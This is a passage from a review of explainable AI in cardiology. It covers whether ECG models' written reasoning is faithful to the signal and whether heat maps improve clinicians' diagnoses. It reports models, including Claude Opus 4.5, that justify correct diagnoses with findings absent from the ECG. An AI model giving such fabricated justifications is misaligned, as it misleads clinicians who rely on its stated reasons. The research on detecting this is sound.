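Jin and colleagues tried to fix this for ECG-R1. Their software measured the intervals and wave heights in each lead, and a language model used the measurements and the rules in a textbook chapter to write 30,000 step-by-step readings. The team then rewarded ECG-R1 for including the key evidence as well as for the right diagnosis. This should make the findings more accurate, but the model can earn either reward without the other, so the rewards don't force the diagnosis to depend on the evidence.

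### Are the stated findings in the ECG?

Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?*, use a language model to split an explanation into separate findings, such as "irregular RR intervals", and to write and run a short program that looks for each one in the signal. When they tested this checker on cardiologists' notes, it confirmed 83% of the individual findings, and every finding in 67% of the notes. Physicians reviewed a sample of the failures and attributed 63% to the tool that marks the waves and another 17% to errors in the cardiologists' notes. When the researchers reversed the findings, for example from a raised to a lowered ST segment, the checker confirmed every finding in only 12% of the notes.

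A completely truthful explanation would therefore fail this check about a third of the time, but the models did far worse than the cardiologists. Two models with encoders built for signals did best, with every finding confirmed in 25% to 30% of their explanations, and only on some tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached about 15% on all four tasks, and most other results were below 10%. At least half of the findings were confirmed in 70% to 80% of explanations, so a typical explanation mixes true and false findings.

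In one example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 correctly diagnosed a heart attack but justified it with "deep QS complexes" and deep Q waves that were not in the ECG. It gave the diagnosis before the reasons. A doctor who checked only the diagnosis would have marked this as a success. By contrast, OpenTSLM, a small model trained on signals, correctly described inverted T waves but failed to connect them with a thickened left ventricle.

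Xu and colleagues also compared these scores with the accuracy of the final diagnosis. Accuracy had a correlation of only 0.18 with the truth of the findings, but 0.70 with the quality of the medical argument. The scoring method partly explains the second correlation, because an argument was scored by whether it matched published criteria for the patient's true diagnosis. A model that has the right diagnosis and repeats the textbook criteria for it will score well. The first correlation is more informative, since it means that accuracy is a very poor indicator of whether the findings are real.

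### Taking the patient's ECG away

Oh and colleagues tested models on each step of a diagnosis, using more than 6,400 cases, half of them positive, that cover 17 diagnoses. The model first answers whether the ECG shows a given condition, such as left bundle branch block. For each finding that the diagnosis requires, it must then choose the right criterion, decide whether the finding is present, locate and measure it, and decide whether there is enough evidence yet. Software derived the correct answers from the signals, and physicians checked a sample.

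On the cases from PTB-XL, ECG-R1 got 86% of the initial diagnoses right but completed 6% of the chains without an error. No model in the study completed more than 7%. Random guessing would complete 0.2%. Two physicians who took the same test on 73 of these cases completed 56% and 71%, so the questions can be answered from the image.

The low completion rates overstate how badly the models read ECGs, because one wrong answer in about eight questions fails the whole chain and some models had trouble with the format. Even when ECG-R1 received all the correct findings, it often chose the option that further findings were required. Removing that option raised its accuracy from about 23% to about 90%.

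The most informative experiment replaced the patient's ECG with one from a patient with a different diagnosis, or left the ECG out. In the table, "steps passed" is how many of the four steps a model got right, on average, for each finding before its first mistake.

| Model and measure (PTB-XL cases) | Patient's own ECG | Another patient's ECG | No ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-R1, initial diagnosis correct | 86% | 54% | 50% |
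| ECG-R1, steps passed | 1.79 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| GEM, initial diagnosis correct | 84% | 55% | 55% |
| GEM, steps passed | 1.34 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, initial diagnosis correct | 64% | 56% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, steps passed | 2.08 | 1.85 | 1.88 |

Without the right ECG, diagnostic accuracy fell to roughly the level of guessing, so the models do use the recording. The answers about individual findings hardly changed. This is unsurprising for the first step, which needs only textbook knowledge, but the ECG also added little in the later steps, where it should help. Oh and colleagues conclude that the models take a general impression from the ECG and cannot pin down the details. If so, a detailed explanation from one of these models can't be an accurate account of how it reached the diagnosis. However, the experiment tested answers to set questions, not the explanations that the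 models write unprompted, and newer general models may read waveforms better.

### DeepArrhythmia: deleting the evidence in the text

Checking a model's findings against the ECG signal can show that a stated reason is false, but not that a true finding was the reason for the diagnosis. To test that, researchers have to change the finding and see whether the diagnosis changes, as *DeepArrhythmia* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) did.

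DeepArrhythmia labels each heartbeat in a ten-second recording as normal, supraventricular (an early beat from above the ventricles), ventricular (an early beat from the ventricles) or a fusion of a normal and a ventricular beat. One tool locates the beats. If the language model's first answer is not confident enough, a second tool measures their timing and shape, and a third writes a description of them. The language model receives all of this before it gives its final answer, so the description is an input to the diagnosis, unlike a report written afterwards.

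The team chose 160 beats from the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, a standard collection of annotated recordings. Each explanation relied on the width of the QRS complex, the P wave or the regularity of the RR interval (the time between beats). The team disturbed that cue and recorded whether the model still labelled the beat correctly. As a control, they disturbed an unrelated part of the recording.

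| Cue in the explanation | Correct after disturbing the cue | Correct after disturbing an unrelated part |
|---|---|---|
| QRS width | 1 of 53 | 51 of 53 |
| P wave | 1 of 54 | 49 of 54 |
| RR interval | 1 of 53 | 48 of 53 |
| All | 3 of 160 (1.9%) | 148 of 160 (92.5%) |

Li and colleagues call the explanations "at least partially faithful". The difference is far too large to be chance, and it shows that the model depends on these cues. But the control was an unrelated region rather than a different cue, so the test can't establish whether the text names the cue that mattered most for a particular beat. QRS width, P waves and beat timing are the main features that distinguish these types of beat, so any accurate classifier should react when one of them is disturbed. A program that picked one of the three cues at random for each beat might pass the same test.

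A stricter test would disturb the QRS complex in two groups of beats, one where the text cites QRS width and one where it cites only timing. If accuracy fell equally in both groups, the choice of cue in the text would give no information about the model. If accuracy fell much more in the first group, the description "partially faithful" would have stronger support.

Accuracy after the disturbance was also well below the 25% expected from random guessing among four labels. The disturbance probably made one kind of beat look like another. If a supraventricular beat no longer arrives early, "normal" is a reasonable answer, even though the test counts it as wrong.

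Other results from the same study suggest that the written description matters less than the measurements. On the MIT-BIH recordings, the full system had a macro-F1 of 0.593, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed beats and false alarms and is averaged over the types of beat. The score fell to 0.569 without the tool that writes the descriptions and to 0.353 without the tool that measures the beats. For about 30% of the recordings, the model was confident enough to skip both tools, so no description contributed to the answer and any explanation generated for those beats would be post hoc.

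To train the tool that writes these descriptions, the team gave Gemini 3.1 the correct label for each beat and had it explain the beat. The tool doesn't receive the label when it describes a new beat, but it learned from texts written to justify a known answer.

### Changing the reasoning inside the model

Researchers can also test during training how much a model depends on the ECG. *ECG Mirage* (2026) studies models that predict intensive care admission or deterioration from emergency records and an ECG image. Such a model might do better with an ECG than without one, yet do just as well with another patient's ECG. To prevent this, the study trained models to favour the correct outcome more strongly with the patient's own ECG than with another patient's. This improved accuracy and widened the gap between the two conditions. The method makes a model depend more on the ECG as a whole, but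 not on any particular finding it might mention.

The usual way to test whether a particular reasoning step matters is to edit the written step and see whether the model's answer changes. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026), a study of language models outside medicine, examines how much this method overstates faithfulness. Its own test leaves the text unchanged and replaces the model's internal numbers at the point where it wrote a step with those from a version in which the step came out differently. The step counts as a real cause only if the answer changes to the one the new version implies. Of the two models tested, the more capable one relied on its stated steps more consistently, while the weaker one's stated steps stopped affecting its answers as the tasks became harder.

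For an ECG model, researchers would replace the internal numbers behind "the QRS complex is wide" with those behind "the QRS complex is narrow", then check whether the diagnosis changes from a ventricular beat to a supraventricular one. The test requires access to the model's internals, so researchers could run it on ECG-R1, which anyone can download, but not on a commercial model they can only query over the internet.

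## Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

Even an explanation that gives a model's real reasons helps patients only if clinicians decide better with it than without it. Most cardiac studies have asked clinicians only whether they liked an explanation or whether it made them trust the model more. Two studies of heart ultrasound compared the diagnoses clinicians made after seeing only a model's answer with those they made after also seeing a heat map. The heat maps did not help in either study, and in some conditions the clinicians made more mistakes with them.

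### Liking, trusting, deciding, rejecting

Suppose a network flags an ECG for a blocked coronary artery, and the software lays a heat map over the trace. Researchers can study the map's effect on the cardiologist in four ways:

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| She likes the explanation | Ratings of clarity or helpfulness | Whether it changes any diagnosis |
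| She trusts the model more | Ratings of confidence in the model | Whether the model deserves it |
| She decides more accurately | Her diagnoses with and without the explanation, checked against the right answer | Whether she is simply copying the model |
| She knows when to reject the model | The same comparison, split into cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong | Whether she would do the same on a busy ward |

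Doctors' accuracy can improve without their judgment improving. A doctor who reads 80% of ECGs correctly on her own could reach 90% by copying a network with that accuracy, but she would then catch none of its mistakes.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, studied clinicians who estimated a fetus's age from ultrasound images. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and they measure reliance by how far a person moves towards the model's estimate:

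weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates a fetus's age at 200 days, sees the model's estimate of 220 and settles on 213, she has moved 13 of the 20 days toward the model's estimate, so her weight is 0.65. Her reliance was appropriate if the model's estimate was closer to the truth than her first estimate. If the fetus was 198 days old, she relied on the model too much.

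### Ratings and trust in ECG studies

*Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification* (Riek, Gokhale and colleagues, 2024) tested saliency maps from a network that detects heart attacks caused by a blocked artery. Three clinicians judged 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain, then looked at the map for each one and answered questions on a scale from −3 to +3. On average, they rated the maps 0.66 for helpfulness and 0.96 for clinical relevance, lower than the 1.71 they gave for their confidence in the network's predictions.

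The clinicians' AUROC was 0.855 and the network's was 0.872. But the clinicians made their diagnoses before they saw the maps, so the study can't show whether a map would have changed any diagnosis. The clinicians also noticed that the maps often emphasised leads I and aVL when other leads had obvious ST changes. Riek and colleagues suspect that this happened because the network's filters run across the 12 leads.

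*Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (Khalid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of boosted decision trees that classifies single heartbeats as normal or abnormal from 40 measurements of the ECG trace. SHAP scores estimate how much each measurement contributed to a prediction, and a language model turns the scores into a short report, for example that a QRS complex of 162 milliseconds and an inverted T wave point to an early beat from the ventricles. Of 12 cardiologists who read such reports, 11 agreed that the reports increased their trust in the prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid.

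With only 12 people, the 95% confidence interval for the trust result runs from 62% to almost 100%. It is also unclear whether the extra trust was beneficial. The cardiologists read reports like the two printed in the paper, which both explain correct results, but the program misses about 7% of abnormal beats. Khalid and colleagues don't describe showing anyone a report on a missed beat, or a prediction without a report for comparison. They state that they measured perceived clarity, trust and usefulness, not the effect on diagnosis.

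Explanations can also lower trust. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, two physicians became less confident in a network after seeing its Grad-CAM maps. The network was originally the discriminator of a GAN, and the researchers had retrained it to tell men's ECGs from women's. The physicians asked to see its predicted probabilities and the make-up of the data, and the researchers suggest that including this information could increase doctors' trust. The network misclassified about a quarter of the test ECGs, so the physicians may have been right to trust it less.

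The experts who tried MiMICRI and the NHS clinicians who liked coloured ECG traces also gave opinions, which can't show whether the explanations would have improved their diagnoses.

### Counting mistakes in heart ultrasound

In Japan, Sakai, Komatsu and colleagues tested an explainable display on 27 examiners looking for heart defects in unborn babies (*Medical Professional Enhancement Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Fetal Cardiac Ultrasound Screening*, 2022). A detector looks for 18 structures, such as the left ventricle and the aorta, in each frame of the ultrasound video. An autoencoder then compresses the detections at each moment into two numbers, which are plotted as a point on a chart, and the points for the whole video form a looping line.

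A normal heart draws a wide loop. If the detector can't find a structure where it should be, part of the loop is missing, and the software turns the lost area into a score:

abnormality score = 1 − (area of this loop / largest area in the test set)

A loop with 40% of the largest area scores 0.6. Because the score is calculated from the loop, the explanation can't contradict it. An examiner can see which part of the loop is missing, but not why the detector failed to find a structure.

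The examiners rated 40 videos, half of them from babies with defects. They then rated the same videos again with the loops and scores beside them.

| Examiners | AUROC unaided | AUROC with the display |
|---|---|---|
| 8 experts | 0.966 | 0.975 |
| 10 fellows, with intermediate experience | 0.829 | 0.890 |
| 9 residents | 0.616 | 0.748 |

Every group improved, and the least experienced improved most. However, the unaided round always came first, so some of the gain may come from seeing the videos a second time. The examiners also never saw the score alone, so the loop may have added nothing beyond the score.

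The score alone had an AUROC of 0.861, so the residents would have done better to follow it than to combine it with their own judgment. Sakai and colleagues conclude that people need experience to understand the explanations. Another possible reason is that nobody had told the examiners how accurate the AI was, so the residents had no reason to defer to it.

Day, Matthew and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction between clinicians and artificial intelligence to detect fetal atrioventricular septal defects*, included the comparison that Sakai's team left out. An atrioventricular septal defect is a hole in the centre of the heart, where the walls between the chambers meet. Ten clinicians at a London hospital (two consultants, three trainee doctors and five sonographers) each classified 500 images as normal or defective. They saw every image four times, in random order and with different amounts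 of help from the model. The model alone classified 79.8% of the images correctly, and the clinicians without its help classified 84.4% correctly.

| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 86.5% | 76.1% |
| Image and the model's answer | 90.8% | 69.3% |
| The same, plus the model's confidence score | About the same | 64.9% |
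| The same, plus a Grad-CAM heat map | About the same | 64.4% |

Seeing the model's answer alone raised clinicians' overall accuracy to 86.5%, although the model was less accurate than they were. Adding more information did not raise it further. For the seven most experienced clinicians, accuracy fell from 88.8% with the answer alone to 87.7% with the heat map.

The last two rows show that the heat map had little effect. It always appeared with the confidence score, and when the model was wrong, most of the extra loss in accuracy came with the score. Adding the map lowered accuracy by only another half a point. But the map was supposed to help clinicians notice the model's mistakes, and it did not.

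These figures give a rough estimate of how often the model must be right for its help to be worthwhile. Showing only the model's answer gained 4.3 points when the model was right and lost 6.8 when it was wrong, so it helps on balance if the model is right more than about 61% of the time. Adding the confidence score and the heat map increases the loss on wrong answers to 11.7 points, which raises the threshold to about 73%. A model can easily lose a few points of accuracy when a hospital changes its ultrasound machines, so the margin above the threshold matters.

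Unlike in real screening, where defects are rare, half of the images showed a defect, and the clinicians knew this. The 500 images also came from only 36 fetuses.

A smaller study from the same London group found a similar result. Khan, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Abstracts from the British Society of Echocardiography annual meeting 2025*, asked eight trainee cardiologists to look for signs of a heart attack in ultrasound clips of the heart. The trainees were right 77% of the time unaided, and seeing the model's prediction did not improve their performance. When they also saw Grad-CAM maps, their accuracy was 72%, and specificity fell from 93.8% to 83.8% (p = 0.046), so they wrongly diagnosed more healthy hearts. The model's test set contained only 25 videos, and the fall in specificity could be due to chance because its p-value is close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

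### Evidence from the rest of medicine

Reviews of the wider literature sound more favourable. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. Their counts for four of the outcomes were:

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
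|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy of decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Not accepting wrong predictions | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The row on decisions overstates the case for explanations, because a study could count as positive if clinicians did better with an explained model than with no model. For example, Ud Din and colleagues cite a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without the model, 87.7% with its prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The prediction accounted for nearly all of the gain, and the map's added effect was not statistically significant.

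The typical study was also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps while treating real patients, and did not change their diagnoses. In another, 28 clinicians working on breast cancer understood the explanations less well as the detail increased, and agreed with the correct diagnosis less often.

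Results on trust are also mixed. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten studies. Five reported that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and in two the effect depended on the explanation. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that trust is not good in itself, since a doctor can trust a wrong recommendation. In one of the studies, which had 41 practitioners, explanations made participants more inclined to accept recommendations but did not help them spot the incorrect ones.

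Averages can also hide large differences between people. In Nicolson and colleagues' study, nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 images, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with an explanation that compared parts of the image with training images of known age. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate and to 14.3 with the explanations, but the second drop was not significant. The model's own error was 9.4 days.

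Some participants did worse with the explanations than without them. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before the explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Nicolson and colleagues found no characteristic, such as age or experience, that predicted who would benefit. Only the participants' opinions, collected afterwards, matched the results, as those who called the explanations helpful had generally improved. Explanations made the group slightly more confident in its estimates, but did not significantly change trust in the model or the share of appropriate reliance, which rose from 65.8% to 69.2%.

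Nicolson and colleagues point out that sonographers don't normally estimate age by eye, so they may have deferred to the model more than they would on a familiar task.

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of whether explanations protect against a faulty model. Clinicians in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease was the cause. Physician's Weekly reports that each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. According to the magazine The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians also saw explanations and 231 did not.

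Standard predictions with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 points over the baseline. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations openly pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. They were not misleading in the way the invented hospital's heat map was. Even a faithful explanation can therefore fail if the doctor doesn't recognise the warning in it or doesn't act on it.

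### How a convincing explanation does harm

A doctor can use an explanation to reject a wrong result only if explanations of wrong results tend to look different from explanations of right ones. Suppose that 80% of a network's alarms are right, so the odds that an alarm is right are 4 to 1. When a cardiologist sees a convincing map, the odds become:

odds after = odds before × (share of right alarms with a convincing map / share of wrong alarms with a convincing map)

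If 90% of the right alarms and 30% of the wrong ones come with a convincing map, the odds that an alarm with such a map is right rise to 12 to 1, or about 92%, and the cardiologist has good reason to be more confident. If the method produces convincing maps for 90% of both, the odds stay at 4 to 1, and a convincing map gives her no reason to be more confident.

The maps in the invented hospital were of this kind because they highlighted the QRS complex in every patient, with or without heart failure. Real methods that favour tall waves, including several that Gumpfer and colleagues tested, could have the same effect when a doctor expects the QRS complex to be highlighted.

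Clinicians' habits can make this worse. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe interviews with physicians and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs. Some sometimes skipped the explanations because they found them long or redundant, or because reading them delayed the decision. Others looked at an explanation only to confirm what they already thought. A heat map over the ST segment makes that easy because it marks a place without giving a reason, so a doctor who already suspects a heart attack can supply her own.

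Both studies with a positive result in the last row of Ud Din's table added a safeguard. In one, the software made clinicians stop and think before accepting an answer. The other showed them contrasting explanations instead of a single one. This suggests that a display may have to interrupt clinicians to protect them from the model's mistakes, although two studies are too few to be sure.

### The proposed randomised reader study

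*From signal to bedside* (Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman, 2026), a letter published in the *European Heart Journal – Digital Health* in June 2026, responds to the Utrecht tests of heat maps. It argues that researchers need evidence of how well an explained model predicts, whether its explanations are faithful, and how those explanations affect clinical decisions. Arends and colleagues had covered faithfulness. For decisions, the letter calls for randomised reader studies that compare clinicians who see only an AI's predictions with clinicians who also see an explanation.

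Bhardwaj and colleagues propose measuring diagnostic accuracy, confidence calibration and the error override rate. Confidence calibration is how closely clinicians' confidence matches how often they are right, so a well-calibrated doctor who says she is 80% sure is right about 80% of the time. The error override rate is the share of the model's wrong results that clinicians reject. An explanation that raised accuracy but lowered the override rate would be making clinicians defer more to the model when it is wrong.

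Studies close to this design exist, though not on ECGs. Day and colleagues compared answers with and without explanations and counted mistakes separately for cases where the model was wrong, but their clinicians could choose only "normal" or "defect", so the study can't measure calibration. In general medicine, Jabbour and colleagues randomised clinicians to see explanations or not. In cardiology, *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026) compared reporting with and without AI guidance. The AUROC was 0.883 with guidance and 0.865 without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.064). That comparison can't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction.

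For ECGs, Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet adequately studied whether a heat map makes a cardiologist's confidence more accurate or draws her attention to the wrong thing. A German group, Krishna, Lang and colleagues, had reported in January 2026 in *Unlocking the black box* that three heat-map methods highlighted different parts of the same ECG when applied to a network that detects heart attacks in emergency patients. They planned a systematic evaluation with clinical specialists next.

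A good trial would need many wrong predictions, which accurate networks seldom make. Suppose doctors reject 50% of a network's errors without explanations and 60% with them. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference takes about 385 readings of wrong results in each group. If the network is wrong on one ECG in ten, each group has to read almost 4,000 ECGs, or the researchers have to add errors on purpose. Day and colleagues had about 100 wrong answers among their 500 images because their model was fairly weak. But doctors who see many added errors will soon become more suspicious than they would be on a ward.

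The trial could also include a group that sees false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes such a test for software that recommends insulin doses. The researchers shuffled the contributions assigned to the patient's characteristics and showed these false explanations to doctors without telling them. An ECG trial could instead show a heat map from another patient. If doctors who saw these maps gained as much confidence as those who saw the real ones, their confidence would not depend on what the maps showed.

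Bhardwaj and colleagues also want studies in normal hospital work that give heat maps to some doctors and not others, to see whether the maps change decisions such as admitting a patient or ordering more tests. These studies should also record whether doctors looked at the maps, as the emergency physicians in Ud Din's review show. If the maps change no diagnoses, the doctors may have considered them and disagreed, or never read them.
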